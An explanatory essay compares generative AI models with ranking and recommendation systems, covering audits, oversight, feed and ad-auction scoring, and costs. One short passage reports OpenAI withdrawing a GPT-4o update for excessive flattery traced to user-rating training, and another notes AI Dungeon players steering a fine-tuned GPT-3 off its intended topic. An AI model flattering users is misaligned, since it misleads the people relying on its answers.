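# Public deployment of generative models compared with ranking and recommendation systems

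## Systems that choose and systems that create

Much of the machine learning that people encounter online is either a ranking system or a generative model. A ranking system, such as Google Search, scores existing items like web pages, posts, products or advertisements and puts them in order for a user. A generative model, such as the one behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, produces new text, images, sound, video or code. According to an argument about public scrutiny of AI from about 2021, generative models had so far been much less open to the public than ranking systems. The foundation model, a new class of general-purpose model, was expected to change that soon, which would give outsiders more reason to inspect and restrain what generative systems do.

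Suppose someone types "which running shoes should I buy?" into a search engine. The engine compares the words with an index of pages that people and companies have already published, scores the pages by how well they seem to fit, and lists the highest-scoring ones first. The top results might be a magazine's test of twenty shoes, followed by a shop's category page and a forum thread about sore knees. The engine wrote none of these pages, and the person still has to open one and decide whether to trust it.

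A recommender system is a ranking system that picks items for a user who has not typed a query, as in a social media feed. It uses a record of what the user has watched, bought or lingered over. If that record is full of marathon videos, the system may well show a shoe review, even though the user never asked about shoes.

Advertising systems also choose, but from advertisements that advertisers supply and pay to have shown. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing Algorithms*, describe how an advertiser might give Google several versions of an advertisement and let the software pick whichever draws the most clicks. A shoe company could submit two lines written by a copywriter, one about speed and one about knees, and the software would select which to show to each person.

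A chatbot that runs on a generative model writes a new answer to each question. Asked about running shoes, it might first ask how far the person runs each week, then name two shoes and explain why a heavier runner may want more cushioning. Reviews in the training data may have shaped the reply, but it isn't tied to a particular review the way a search result is tied to a page. One of the shoes may be discontinued or may never have existed.

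### Foundation models can do either

The term "foundation model" covers systems on both sides of this division, although people often use it to mean "generative model". It comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report by more than a hundred people, most of them at Stanford University. The report defines a foundation model as any model that developers train on broad data, generally using self-supervision at scale, and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. In self-supervision, the training task comes from the data itself, with no human labelling. The language model BERT, for example, learned by predicting words missing from sentences. Since almost any text can be used this way, the training data can be very large and varied.

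Such a model is unfinished, which is why the report uses the word "foundation". Developers adapt it either by training it further on examples of a particular task, which is called fine-tuning, or by writing an instruction, called a prompt. OpenAI's GPT-3 made prompting practical. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), against 1.5 billion in its predecessor GPT-2, and it could do a passable job on many tasks from a written description alone, although nobody had specifically trained it to do so or expected that it would. A product also needs rules that restrict the output, and perhaps a filter for abusive language or a check of each answer against documents. The resulting adapted system may behave worse than the model alone, or much better.

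The definition of a foundation model does not require it to write anything. Bommasani and colleagues give two examples of models in use in 2021. GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, used OpenAI's Codex model to write code. Google Search, which by their figure had 4 billion users, relied on BERT as one of the signals for its results. Copilot was a new product whose users knew that a machine was writing, while BERT upgraded an existing service that still gave users pages to choose from.

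Henderson, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Models and Fair Use*, distinguish generative from non-generative uses by the form of the output. A non-generative use typically produces a single value, such as a category for a text or a number estimated from an image, while a generative use produces longer, free-form output. BERT is mostly used for non-generative tasks, and GPT-3 and the image model DALL·E for generative ones. They add that developers can modify most foundation models for either purpose, and that many tasks lie on a spectrum between the two.

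The shoe question illustrates such a spectrum. The same language model could score fifty reviews for relevance, copy out the sentence in the best review that names a winner, condense five reviews into a paragraph, or write advice with no review at hand. The first is plain ranking and the last is clearly generation, but I would not expect two people to agree on exactly where the change happens.

 

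Search engineers already use models both to choose content and to create it. Manning's *Foundation models and emerging search paradigms*, a textbook chapter, covers language models that interpret queries and match them to documents, and others that summarise the results or compose an answer. Meta (2025) describes a large foundation model designed to improve ad recommendations.

Where a use falls on the spectrum can matter in court. Henderson and colleagues think that training a search engine or recommendation system on copyrighted books would probably be lawful under the American fair use doctrine, which permits some copying without a licence. They are much less sure about a model that writes, because its output may resemble the books and compete with them.

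The overlap also complicates forecasts about foundation models. When Bommasani and colleagues wrote, only a limited group of people could use GPT-3, while BERT was helping to rank results on Google, the world's largest search engine. Foundation models could therefore spread widely without many people reading machine-written text.

### Audits and oversight

An algorithm audit systematically tests a system's inputs and outputs to infer how the system behaves and whom it affects. The auditor usually has only black-box access, which means they can query the system and see its outputs but can't see its code or data. Metaxa and colleagues trace the method to social scientists who sent employers matched job applications under different names and counted the replies.

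Their opening example is an audit of Google advertisements. In 2012 Latanya Sweeney, a professor at Harvard, searched Google for her own name and found an advertisement suggesting that she had an arrest record, which she did not. She then collected the advertisements that Google showed for more than 2,000 names of real people, and found them up to 25% more likely to suggest an arrest when the name sounded Black than when it sounded white. The audit did not establish the cause. Advertisers may have targeted those names on purpose, or the software may have favored advertisements that earlier users had clicked. Because advertisers supplied the wording, the audit also showed that a system can do harm purely by choosing what to display.

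Oversight is broader than auditing. It consists of the rules, institutions and powers by which someone other than the developer can inspect, correct or stop a system. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI’s Black Box* (2026), an interview, Danaé Metaxa recalls SABRE, the reservation software that American Airlines developed in 1960 for travel agents. Rival airlines noticed that their flights kept going missing from its search results, and they audited the system by compiling data on the pattern. The company's president, in Metaxa's paraphrase, replied that of course the system favoured American, because that was why they had built it. The finding was hardly in dispute, but it changed little by itself. Oversight came from the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US regulator of the time, which had opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned what it called "display bias".

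Goodman and Trehu, in *Algorithmic Auditing*, mention several ways audits can support oversight, through industry codes, new regulatory requirements and immunity from liability for companies that submit to an audit. They note that regulators may also rely on audits to enforce consumer protection law. But Head and Metaxa, in *AI Auditing*, slides for a 2026 university course, cite work by Birhane and colleagues in which only some audits led to anyone being held accountable.

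### The argument in four premises

The argument from 2021 has four steps:

1. Generative models were less public-facing than ranking systems.
2. There were reasons for this.
3. Foundation models would make generative systems far more widespread.
4. That would raise the need for auditing and oversight.

"Public-facing" here means that ordinary people can use a system directly. A program that sorts job applications for an employer is not public-facing, because it affects the applicants but they cannot use it.

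Everything needed to make the argument had been published by the end of 2021. Bommasani and colleagues wrote of the "impending widespread deployment" of foundation models and wanted much more rigorous testing and auditing of those that affect people's lives, though they did not base this on a comparison of generation with ranking. Their discussion of social impact contrasts research with deployment: most public knowledge about foundation models came from research, while companies deployed them under proprietary practices, often on private data.

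The literature on auditing was largely about systems that choose. In a monograph published in November 2021, Metaxa and colleagues introduce algorithms as gatekeepers to information and refer to "algorithmically-curated content". Bandy, in a review of earlier audits titled *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), called for more work on advertising and found little research on Twitter, LinkedIn and TikTok, which all rank what their users see.

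*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023), from a study group on AI governance, gives a fuller statement two years later. It notes that some generative services existed before 2022 but general users had limited access to them, that the number of users then rose very fast, and that such services might become clients for audits in future. This covers most of the argument, partly in hindsight, but does not include the comparison with ranking systems or explain why access had been limited.

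That missing reason matters to the forecast of wide use. If companies kept generative models back because the output was poor, a better model removes the obstacle and the forecast follows almost directly. But if they feared what people would do with convincing fake text, a better model gives them more reason to worry. Bommasani and colleagues observed that in 2021 there was not even agreement on when a model was safe to release.

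The comparison depends on the measure used, such as direct use or exposure. Exposure is how many people receive a system's output and how often, whether or not they know it. Someone who reads a machine-translated page has received generated text without opening a generative product, so a model could have few direct users and still have a large audience.

Later writers treat the forecast as fulfilled. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes a wave of generative applications for businesses and consumers, and Washington (2025), in *Fragile foundations*, finds generative AI embedded in everyday life after only three years, with little scrutiny of the underlying technology. Both describe a trend without measuring it against the use of search engines or feeds.

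The last premise involves two problems. Wider use of any technology exposes more people to its faults. Foundation models add a second problem, because many products may rest on one model and inherit its defects. Bommasani and colleagues call this tendency homogenization. It can lead to a monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model and so make the same mistakes. An auditor who tests one product at a time could miss the common source. *Auditing large language models* (2023) therefore holds that audits of individual applications are important but need to be supplemented with new forms of supervision and control.

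Bommasani and colleagues also warned against relying on audits that begin only after developers have settled the technical design and decided to deploy. They wanted social and ethical considerations to be part of the work from the start. On that view, a greater need for oversight does not simply mean more audits.

Ranking systems already needed considerable oversight when generative models had few public users, and the premise does not imply otherwise. Sweeney's advertisements and the SABRE listings caused harm without generating anything, and the Transparency Index likens the growing secrecy around foundation models to the opacity of social media. The argument therefore has to show that the spread of generative models added to the need for oversight.

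## How public generative systems were before ChatGPT

Google Translate seems to contradict the first premise, that generative models were less public-facing than ranking systems. Translate generates new text each time someone uses it, and it had more than 500 million users in 2016, six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The premise can be true only if "public-facing" means more than having many users, or if translation differs from the kind of generation people had in mind in 2021.

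### Three senses of "public-facing"

Besides direct use and exposure, "public-facing" can cover people affected by a decision someone else makes with the system. When the police compare a photograph with a database of faces, the person in the photograph can't operate the software and may never learn that it exists.

Researchers who review audits disagree about what makes a system public. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy counted any system used commercially or in a public setting such as law enforcement, education or public transportation. Bandy rejected 13 papers as "non-public", including a simulation of hypothetical recommendation algorithms, so the test was roughly whether anyone had put the system to real use. In *WEIRD Audits?*, Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024) adopted most of Bandy's method but counted a system as public-facing only if people can interact with it directly,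 which rules out facial recognition by the police. They chose this definition because they wanted to know whether auditors neglect certain countries and languages, and a researcher anywhere can test a search engine, while a police system is often local and closed to outsiders.

Neither definition isolates exposure. Bandy's definition covers it along with everything else. The narrower definition includes a translation program because anyone can open it, regardless of how many people only read its translations.

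The premise was true for decisions about people, but it is harder to judge for use and exposure. Advertising systems influenced who saw job or housing advertisements, and other software scored defendants and loan applicants. Generative models played little part in such decisions in 2021. Bommasani and colleagues worried that the fluency of models like GPT-3 might later lead government agencies to adopt them carelessly.

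### Translation

Google Translate began in 2006 with statistical methods. *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026) describes the language models of that period as records of how often words and short phrases occur, compiled from trillions of words. In 2016 Google began moving to neural networks that built on the sequence-to-sequence design. Such a network reads the source sentence and then writes the translation piece by piece, basing each choice on the source and on what it has written so far. It can produce a sentence that nobody has written before, as the older method often did, so Translate has always been a generative system.

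The figure of 500 million users comes from Google, which also said in April 2016 that it was translating more than 100 billion words a day. The Android app passed 100 million installs in January 2014 and one billion in March 2021, according to *Google Translate* (Pitman, 2021). The install count includes people who stopped using the app, but it leaves out people who used the service on iPhones or the website.

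These company figures are hard to reconcile. The 2016 figure of a hundred billion words a day is about three trillion a month, yet Yao puts the 2026 total at around one trillion a month, with more than a billion people asking for translations. It seems unlikely that translation has fallen by two-thirds in ten years. Google probably counted different things. The 2026 total covers Translate, Search and two visual search tools, and the 2016 figure may have included other services. Even the lower rate would make translation one of the largest uses of generated text before ChatGPT.

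Translate gave users little choice about what to generate. They could enter a love letter or a tax form, but would get back the same text in another language.

### Suggestions in email and search

Google's email products contained generative models from the mid-2010s. Smart Reply, a feature of an app called Inbox by Gmail, offered short answers that a user could send with one tap. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*, explain that it ran on a sequence-to-sequence network, the design that researchers had first applied to translation. Given an incoming message *o*, the network estimates the probability of a reply made up of the words *r*₁ to *r*ₘ by multiplying the probabilities of the individual words:

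P(*r*₁, …, *r*ₘ | *o*) = P(*r*₁ | *o*) × P(*r*₂ | *o*, *r*₁) × … × P(*r*ₘ | *o*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₘ₋₁)

The software can use this formula to write a reply, by picking a likely first word, then a likely second word given the first, and so on. It can also use the formula to work out how probable an existing reply is. In tests the network could write plausible replies of its own, but in the product Google used it to find the best candidates on a list that engineers had built from sentences common in people's email. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes a later version, which was also restricted to a fixed set of replies and typically showed users three of them.

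Smart Reply used a generative model to rank responses from an existing set. By 2016 it was helping with 10% of the replies that people sent from Inbox on their phones. Those replies would count as generative if products were classified by the model inside them. Classifying by what users received seems more sensible here, because every suggestion came from the existing set.

Google's Smart Compose proposes the rest of a sentence while the user is still typing it, generating the text instead of choosing from a fixed list. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that uses the words typed so far, the subject line, any message the user is answering, and the date and time, so it can propose "Good morning" before noon. The system shows a suggestion only when the suggestion's estimated probability passes a threshold. Three years before ChatGPT, Smart Compose was already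 running in Gmail, which more than 1.5 billion people used.

Smart Compose did not generate much text. Chen and colleagues report that it saved its users over one billion characters of typing a week. That averages less than one character a week per Gmail user, though people who had the feature got more. The total comes to only tens of millions of words a day, several thousand times less than Google's 2016 figure for translation. The model also had little room to surprise anyone. One measure engineers used to compare versions was how often a suggestion exactly matched what the person went on to write.

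Search autocomplete is closer to ranking. Google explained in October 2020 that its predictions begin with common and trending searches that match what the user has typed. For a long, unusual query, the software may predict only the ending. For example, few people search for "the name of the thing at the front of a ship", but many search for "the front of a ship", so the system can suggest that ending. The finished query may be a new combination of existing parts, but this is too little generation to reclassify autocomplete as a generative system.

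### Chatbots and voice assistants

Microsoft's XiaoIce is the most serious counterexample to the premise that generative systems had little public use before ChatGPT. Microsoft launched the chatbot in China in May 2014 with the persona of an eighteen-year-old girl. Conversations weren't limited to set tasks, and people talked to it about comics, bad days at work and romantic rejection. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that it had attracted over 660 million "active" users in five countries, on more than 40 platforms including WeChat and Facebook Messenger.

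Zhou and colleagues define "active" as "subscribed", so the 660 million could presumably include people who added XiaoIce to a contact list and soon forgot about it. *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, a paper from January of the same year (2018), gives a lower figure of over 100 million unique users, who had exchanged more than 30 billion conversation turns with the chatbot, or around 300 each. The average session in China lasted 23 turns, so that would be about 13 sessions per person, and many users evidently came back. The lower figure is safer to use, and it is still very large for a product that English-language accounts of generative AI often leave out.

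It is harder to say how much of XiaoIce's conversation was generated. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) describes two sources of replies, databases of existing text and a neural network that composes replies on the spot. The user counts cover both, so they don't show that a hundred million people were regularly reading generated replies. XiaoIce does show that a company could offer open-ended conversation to the public years before ChatGPT.

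Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant had a comparable reach. Google said in January 2020 that more than 500 million people used its assistant every month. Users could say anything to these assistants, but the software generally matched the request to a predefined command, then filled in a template or read out part of a web page. From 2017 Google Assistant used WaveNet, a neural network that generates the sound of speech, to produce its voice. WaveNet was, strictly speaking, a generative model with a mass audience, but it had no influence on what the assistant said.

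### GPT-3 products and face-swap apps

GPT-3 could have supplied what the assistants lacked, but the public mostly used it through other companies' products, which sent text to the model through an interface and received a continuation. The best known was AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that first ran on GPT-2 and adopted GPT-3 in 2020. Players could type any action, and the model would continue the story from there. Few earlier products had given ordinary people such free use of a large language model. The game had somewhat over a million players.

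Other products built on the same interface wrote advertising copy or answered questions about a company's documents. In March 2021 OpenAI said that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 and that together they generated about 4.5 billion words a day. This was much more text than Smart Compose produced, but less than a twentieth of what Google said it was translating in 2016.

Face-swap apps let the public generate video. The Chinese app Zao, which could put a user's face into a film clip from a single photograph, reached the top of Apple's Chinese app store within days of its release in 2019. Making a clip took no skill, but users could only choose from a menu of scenes.

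The gap between the number of people who use a generative system and the number who see its output is particularly wide for video, because one person can make a clip that millions of others watch. Download figures for the apps don't include those viewers. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* mentions fake videos of celebrities among the problems that people had been discussing since the late 2010s.

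### BERT and the reach of ranking systems

BERT was very probably the foundation model that reached the most people before ChatGPT, and it reached them through ranking. Google announced in October 2019 that it was applying BERT to search results and to featured snippets, the extracts from web pages that appear above the ordinary results. Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* gives the example of the query "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa". The older software had ignored the word "to" and returned pages for Americans going to Brazil. BERT processes each word in relation to the words on both sides of it, so it could identify the direction of travel.

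Google first used BERT for English-language searches in the United States, where it expected the model to help with one query in ten (Abril, 2019, *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here’s How*). Google extended this to over 70 languages in December 2019 (Search Engine Land, 2020, *Google*). By October 2020, it was using BERT in almost every English query. People didn't have to sign up or learn how to write a prompt, and most who benefited had probably never heard of BERT.

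In 2021 Google introduced MUM, a model that can generate language as well as interpret it, but at first used it to help people find information. Google's *How AI powers great search results* describes these early uses as very specialised, such as improving searches for information about COVID-19 vaccines.

Search had 4 billion users and handled billions of queries a day. Facebook, whose feed is a recommender system, reported 2.9 billion monthly users at the end of that year, and TikTok announced in September that it had reached one billion. These audiences overlap heavily, so the figures can't be added together. Advertising systems reached most of the same people, since all three companies sell advertisements that software selects for each user.

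Generative models already had a mass public before ChatGPT. Google Translate had between 500 million and a billion users, fewer than Google Search or Facebook but roughly as many as TikTok. Translated pages and messages also reached people who had never opened a translation app.

Before ChatGPT, few people could ask a system for whatever they wanted and have it compose the answer. Translate composed its output but accepted only one kind of request, while voice assistants accepted any kind of request but composed very little of their output. AI Dungeon and some other GPT-3 products took open-ended requests and composed the answers, but their audience was tiny compared with that of any large feed. XiaoIce is the exception, though how big an exception depends on how many of its replies came from the neural network.

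In 2016 Google began letting neural networks write translations for hundreds of millions of people. That year it also used a network of the same general design to suggest email replies, but limited the suggestions to sentences from a prepared list. The narrower premise therefore doesn't fit the idea that companies simply lacked generative models good enough for the public.

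## Why choosing was easier to offer the public than creating

Limiting Smart Reply to a prepared list made its suggestions less varied, but engineers could read the whole list before users saw any of it. Feeds, search results and advertising have a weaker form of this advantage, because their contents exist before the software chooses among them. These systems also get feedback more easily and need less computation than a large model that writes text.

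### How a feed ranks posts

In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced together how large feeds work from company blogs, academic papers, journalism and leaked documents. They found that the platforms follow much the same steps. The software starts with everything it could show, which may be millions of posts, and automated filters remove material that breaks the platform's rules. A fast, rough model then cuts the rest to about 500 candidates that the user might want.

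A slower and more accurate model takes each candidate and estimates the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. For a user *u* and an item *i*:

score(*u*, *i*) = *w*₁ × P(action 1 | *u*, *i*) + *w*₂ × P(action 2 | *u*, *i*) + …

The software sorts the candidates by score, then usually makes some final changes so that the top of the feed isn't ten posts about the same thing.

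X, formerly Twitter, describes its feed in these terms, and in August 2026 it published the feed's weights. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists 20 points for sharing a post by copying its link, 5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Some weights are negative, such as the −234 for reporting a post given in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code.

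Suppose three posts are candidates for a place in a runner's feed. The weights below are X's, limited to four actions, and the probabilities are invented.

| Post | Like (0.5) | Reply (5) | Copy link (20) | Report (−234) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about sore knees | 5% | 6% | 0.4% | 0.01% | 0.38 |
| Photo of a finish line | 20% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.17 |
| Rant against joggers | 4% | 9% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.10 |

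The question's score is 0.5 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.06 + 20 × 0.004 − 234 × 0.0001, or about 0.38. It beats the photo, which the user is four times as likely to like, because replies count for much more than likes. The rant comes last only because of the predicted reports. If the predicted chance of a report were 0.05% instead of 0.2%, the rant would score 0.45 and rank first.

The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that one user will like or report a post, not by the total number of likes or reports. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny and has little effect on the score without a large weight. When X released the code, some people divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

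X then adjusts the sums. For example, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a post from an account the user doesn't follow keeps 75%. X shows the user 35 of the few thousand candidates.

Engineers can change the weights without retraining the model. Social Media Today listed an earlier version of the formula, in which a reply was worth 13.5 and a like 0.5. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a set of notes on successive releases of the code, a user named Mick records four changes to the weight for "not interested" between August and December 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72. If a feed shows too much of something, the company can often lower a number, but a language model has no comparable number that would make it invent fewer facts.

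### How an auction ranks advertisements

Google's *The ad auction* uses a search for "pizza delivery" as its example. The software finds advertisements whose keywords match the search, then discards any that aren't eligible, such as those aimed at another country, and any that fall below a minimum quality. It ranks the rest by a combination of the advertiser's bid, the quality of the advertisement and its landing page, and the context of the search.

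Early search auctions ranked advertisers by bid alone. *Ranking and Tradeoffs in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2013) explains that Google then began ranking them by bid times the estimated likelihood of a click. Advertisers pay only when someone clicks, so this product is what one view of the advertisement is worth to the advertiser.

Imagine that three shops are bidding for the search "running shoes":

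| Shop | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Bid × click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.50 | 4% | 6 cents |
| B | $2.50 | 2% | 5 cents |
| C | $4.00 | 1% | 4 cents |

Shop A wins with the lowest bid, and it doesn't pay the full $1.50. According to Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)*, an advertiser pays only what it needs to clear the minimum thresholds and beat the competitor immediately below. Leaving the thresholds aside, shop A has to match the 5 cents Google could expect each time it showed shop B's advertisement. At shop A's 4% click rate, that means paying $1.25 a click.

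If Google ranked by bid alone, shop C would win and pay shop B's bid of $2.50 per click. But only 1% of people would click, so Google could expect 2.5 cents each time it showed the advertisement. In this example, predicting clicks doubles what the top position earns and gives searchers the advertisement they are most likely to click. A search company could therefore earn money directly from better predictions, which gave it a strong reason to use its best models for ranking.

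### How a language model writes an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens picked, as in the formula for Smart Reply.

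Each word the software picks affects everything that follows. Suppose the text so far is "The best shoe for sore knees is the" and the software picks a brand name that had a probability of 15%. It then has to add one of that brand's model names and a reason to recommend it. If the brand sells no such shoe, the most probable next words may still be a confident description of one.

An answer of 100 tokens is about 75 English words. With 50,257 possible tokens at each step, the number of possible answers is 50,257¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. Almost all of them are gibberish. But even if only five tokens made sense at each step, there would be 5¹⁰⁰ answers, or about 10⁷⁰, far too many for anyone to read in advance.

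A ranking system can also produce more than 10¹⁰⁴ different feeds by choosing and ordering 35 posts from 1,000 candidates. But a moderator who has read the 1,000 posts has read everything those feeds can contain. A moderator who read all 50,257 tokens in GPT-3's vocabulary would still have no idea whether the sentences the model generates are true.

### Screening before anyone sees the output

A ranking system can't show a claim that nobody has published. When a platform removes a post, the post disappears from every user's feed, and an advertising system can reject an advertisement before it enters any auction. The remaining material can still be false or harmful. Software does most of the screening on large platforms and makes many mistakes, and a search engine can rank a false page first.

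Ranking systems can also screen aggressively, because they have plenty of other things to show. X selects 50 posts to fill 35 places, expecting some to fail the checks that come after ranking. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes stricter checks on posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, with filters that catch more spam but also hide more innocent posts. Few users will miss a stranger's post, but a chatbot that blocks its answer has no other answer ready, so it must refuse or write a new one.

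Developers of generative models couldn't anticipate every input or review every output. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, argue that a model's outputs are hard to predict or control even when the input and topic are fixed. Their example of an unexpected input comes from AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. Its makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players could get it to discuss any topic, which gave them access to nearly everything GPT-3 could do.

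Testing a smaller version of a model first doesn't necessarily reveal what a larger one can do. Ganguli and colleagues point to three-digit addition, which GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. A dangerous ability could appear just as suddenly.

Of ranking's advantages, being able to check the options beforehand had weakened least by 2026. Companies train chatbots to refuse certain requests and also filter their output, which stops many bad answers. But the filters have to work on text that didn't exist a moment earlier. No developer can approve a chatbot's possible answers in advance, the way Google approved its email replies.

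### Ten results or one answer

A search engine can return several wrong results on a page and still be useful. If each of ten results independently had a 40% chance of answering the question, at least one would answer it 99.4% of the time. The real figure is lower because websites copy one another's mistakes, and the user still has to recognise the right answer. But the engine doesn't need to put the best result first, as long as a good one is near the top.

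Advertising can tolerate even more failure, at rates that would leave a chatbot with no users. Shop A's advertisement won the auction with a click rate of 4%, so 24 out of 25 people who saw it would not click it.

An item's position affects how many people see it. *Sponsored Search Auctions with Markovian Users* (2008) models a person who looks at the first advertisement, then moves on to each next one with a certain probability. If that probability is always 70%, 49% of people reach the third advertisement. A bad first item therefore does some damage, but many people still see the items below it.

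A single generated answer has to be right by itself. If it contains five factual claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being correct, the whole answer has only about a 77% chance of being correct. A single answer can also hide disagreement between sources. Someone who opens three reviews and finds three different favourite shoes learns that reviewers disagree, while a chatbot may name only one of the shoes.

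Featured snippets and voice assistants singled out one extract, so lists and single answers were never entirely separate. But a snippet at least comes from a page the user can open.

By 2026 the difference had narrowed, partly because models made fewer mistakes. Ganguli and colleagues report that Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, answered 60% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would give 25%. By 2025 leading models were scoring around 90%.

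Open questions about recent events were harder. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists assessed about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to news questions. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and a major inaccuracy in 20%. The assistants were from mid-2025, so these figures probably overstate error rates in late 2026.

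Products that generate answers also give users more ways to check them. Many now link to sources, and all chatbots let users object or ask for more detail. In AI Mode, the version of Google Search that composes an answer, a significant portion of queries lead to a follow-up question, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. A follow-up gives the system another chance to answer correctly, but someone who believes a wrong answer has little reason to ask one.

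### Clicks as feedback

Every time a feed shows a post, it tests a prediction about how the user will respond. If the model predicts a 6% chance of a reply each of the 10,000 times it shows a post, there should be about 600 replies. If there are 300, engineers can find out within hours and train the model on the new data, which users label by using the product. Engineers can also give half the users a different formula and compare the results.

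In a ranking system, the data matters more than the code. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that two algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. A company with a large feed therefore gets the most valuable part of its ranking system, the data, from its users, who supply more of it every day.

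Language models have abundant data for one task, predicting the next token in existing text. Performance on this task improves so regularly with more data, computation and parameters that developers can forecast it. Ganguli and colleagues think these regularities, known as scaling laws, made large investments in such models less risky. But if a misconception is common enough, repeating it may be the best prediction of what people write, even though it is false.

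Users can rate answers, but someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together usually can't tell whether the answer is correct. A thumbs-up may mean only that the answer was clear and friendly. An expert could check it, but if that took ten minutes at $60 an hour, each judgment would cost $10, and a million would cost $10 million. A large feed can quickly collect a million clicks at almost no cost.

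This difference had weakened considerably by 2026 for tasks where software can check the result. Software can run a program's tests or verify a formal proof, so developers can train models on millions of such results without asking a person to judge each one. Medical advice, history and news have no equivalent test.

Using ratings from ordinary users also caused problems. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the updated model was excessively flattering. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

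### Ranking errors are harder to see

Easily collected feedback doesn't make a ranking system safe, because a click shows that something caught a person's attention, not that it did them any good. In the runner's feed, the rant had the highest predicted chance of a reply. People often reply because they are angry, so a feed can score well on engagement by showing upsetting posts. 404 Media (2026) reports on a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* which found that X's feed, by prioritising engagement, showed people more of what they hated.

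Many of the harms of ranking systems are visible only as a pattern across many cases. Suppose a platform shows a job advertisement to 10% of the men who might apply and 8% of the women. A woman who never sees it doesn't know it exists, and every item in her feed may be acceptable, so she has nothing to complain about. Latanya Sweeney needed results for more than 2,000 names to show the pattern in arrest advertisements. In contrast, a single screenshot can show a chatbot's false statement about a named person.

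Publishing a recommendation system's code gives outsiders only a partial view of how it works. Twitter released much of its code in March 2023, but not the trained models or the data behind them, which would have exposed users' private behaviour. Narayanan points out that outsiders therefore couldn't run the system to find out why it had shown a particular post to a particular person. The code did show that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but not how many more people saw those posts, because reach also depends on how users respond.

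The relative lack of scandals about ranking is therefore weak evidence that it did less harm than generation would have done. But it helps explain why ranking was easier to launch, because companies are held responsible for the failures that other people notice, and individual users often can't tell when a ranking is bad.

### What an answer costs and what a search earns

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter for each token. For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, that is about 350 billion operations per token. A 20-token question and a 100-token answer together take about 42 trillion operations.

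Ranking with BERT takes much less computation. The standard version has 110 million parameters, so scoring 100 passages of 100 tokens each takes about 2.2 trillion operations, roughly one-nineteenth as many. Computers can score the passages at the same time, whereas an ordinary language model has to write its tokens one at a time. Ranking results are also easy to reuse. X keeps up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, so refreshing the feed may not require a new round of scoring.

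These counts don't convert directly into money, because chips rarely reach full speed when a model is generating text. Prices are a better guide to cost, although they include a profit or a subsidy. In late 2021 OpenAI charged six cents per thousand tokens for the largest GPT-3 model, so the short exchange would have cost 0.72 cents.

Google said in March 2025 that it was handling more than five trillion searches a year, and its search business earned $198 billion in 2024, or about four cents per search. A short GPT-3 answer at OpenAI's 2021 price would have cost 18% of that. If the prompt also included a few pages of sources, bringing the total to 1,500 tokens, the cost would have risen to nine cents, more than twice what the average search earned.

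Revenue per search also varies widely around the average. A search for running shoes may attract bids from several advertisers, while a question about the Thirty Years' War may attract none, even though it probably needs a longer answer. Cost was therefore a serious obstacle to answering every Google search with a large model, but much less of an obstacle to offering a subscription chatbot or short answers on a few profitable subjects.

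The price of a token then fell steeply. In August 2025 OpenAI charged 40 cents per million output tokens for GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its GPT-5 family. A 100-token answer cost 0.004 cents, compared with 0.6 cents from GPT-3 in 2021. The same answer from the full GPT-5, at $10 per million output tokens, cost 0.1 cents.

Some of the saving from cheaper tokens disappears when a model writes more of them. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and OpenAI charges for that text too. If GPT-5 wrote 5,000 tokens, the output would cost five cents, about as much as a search earns. Companies can limit this cost by reserving the longer process for difficult questions.

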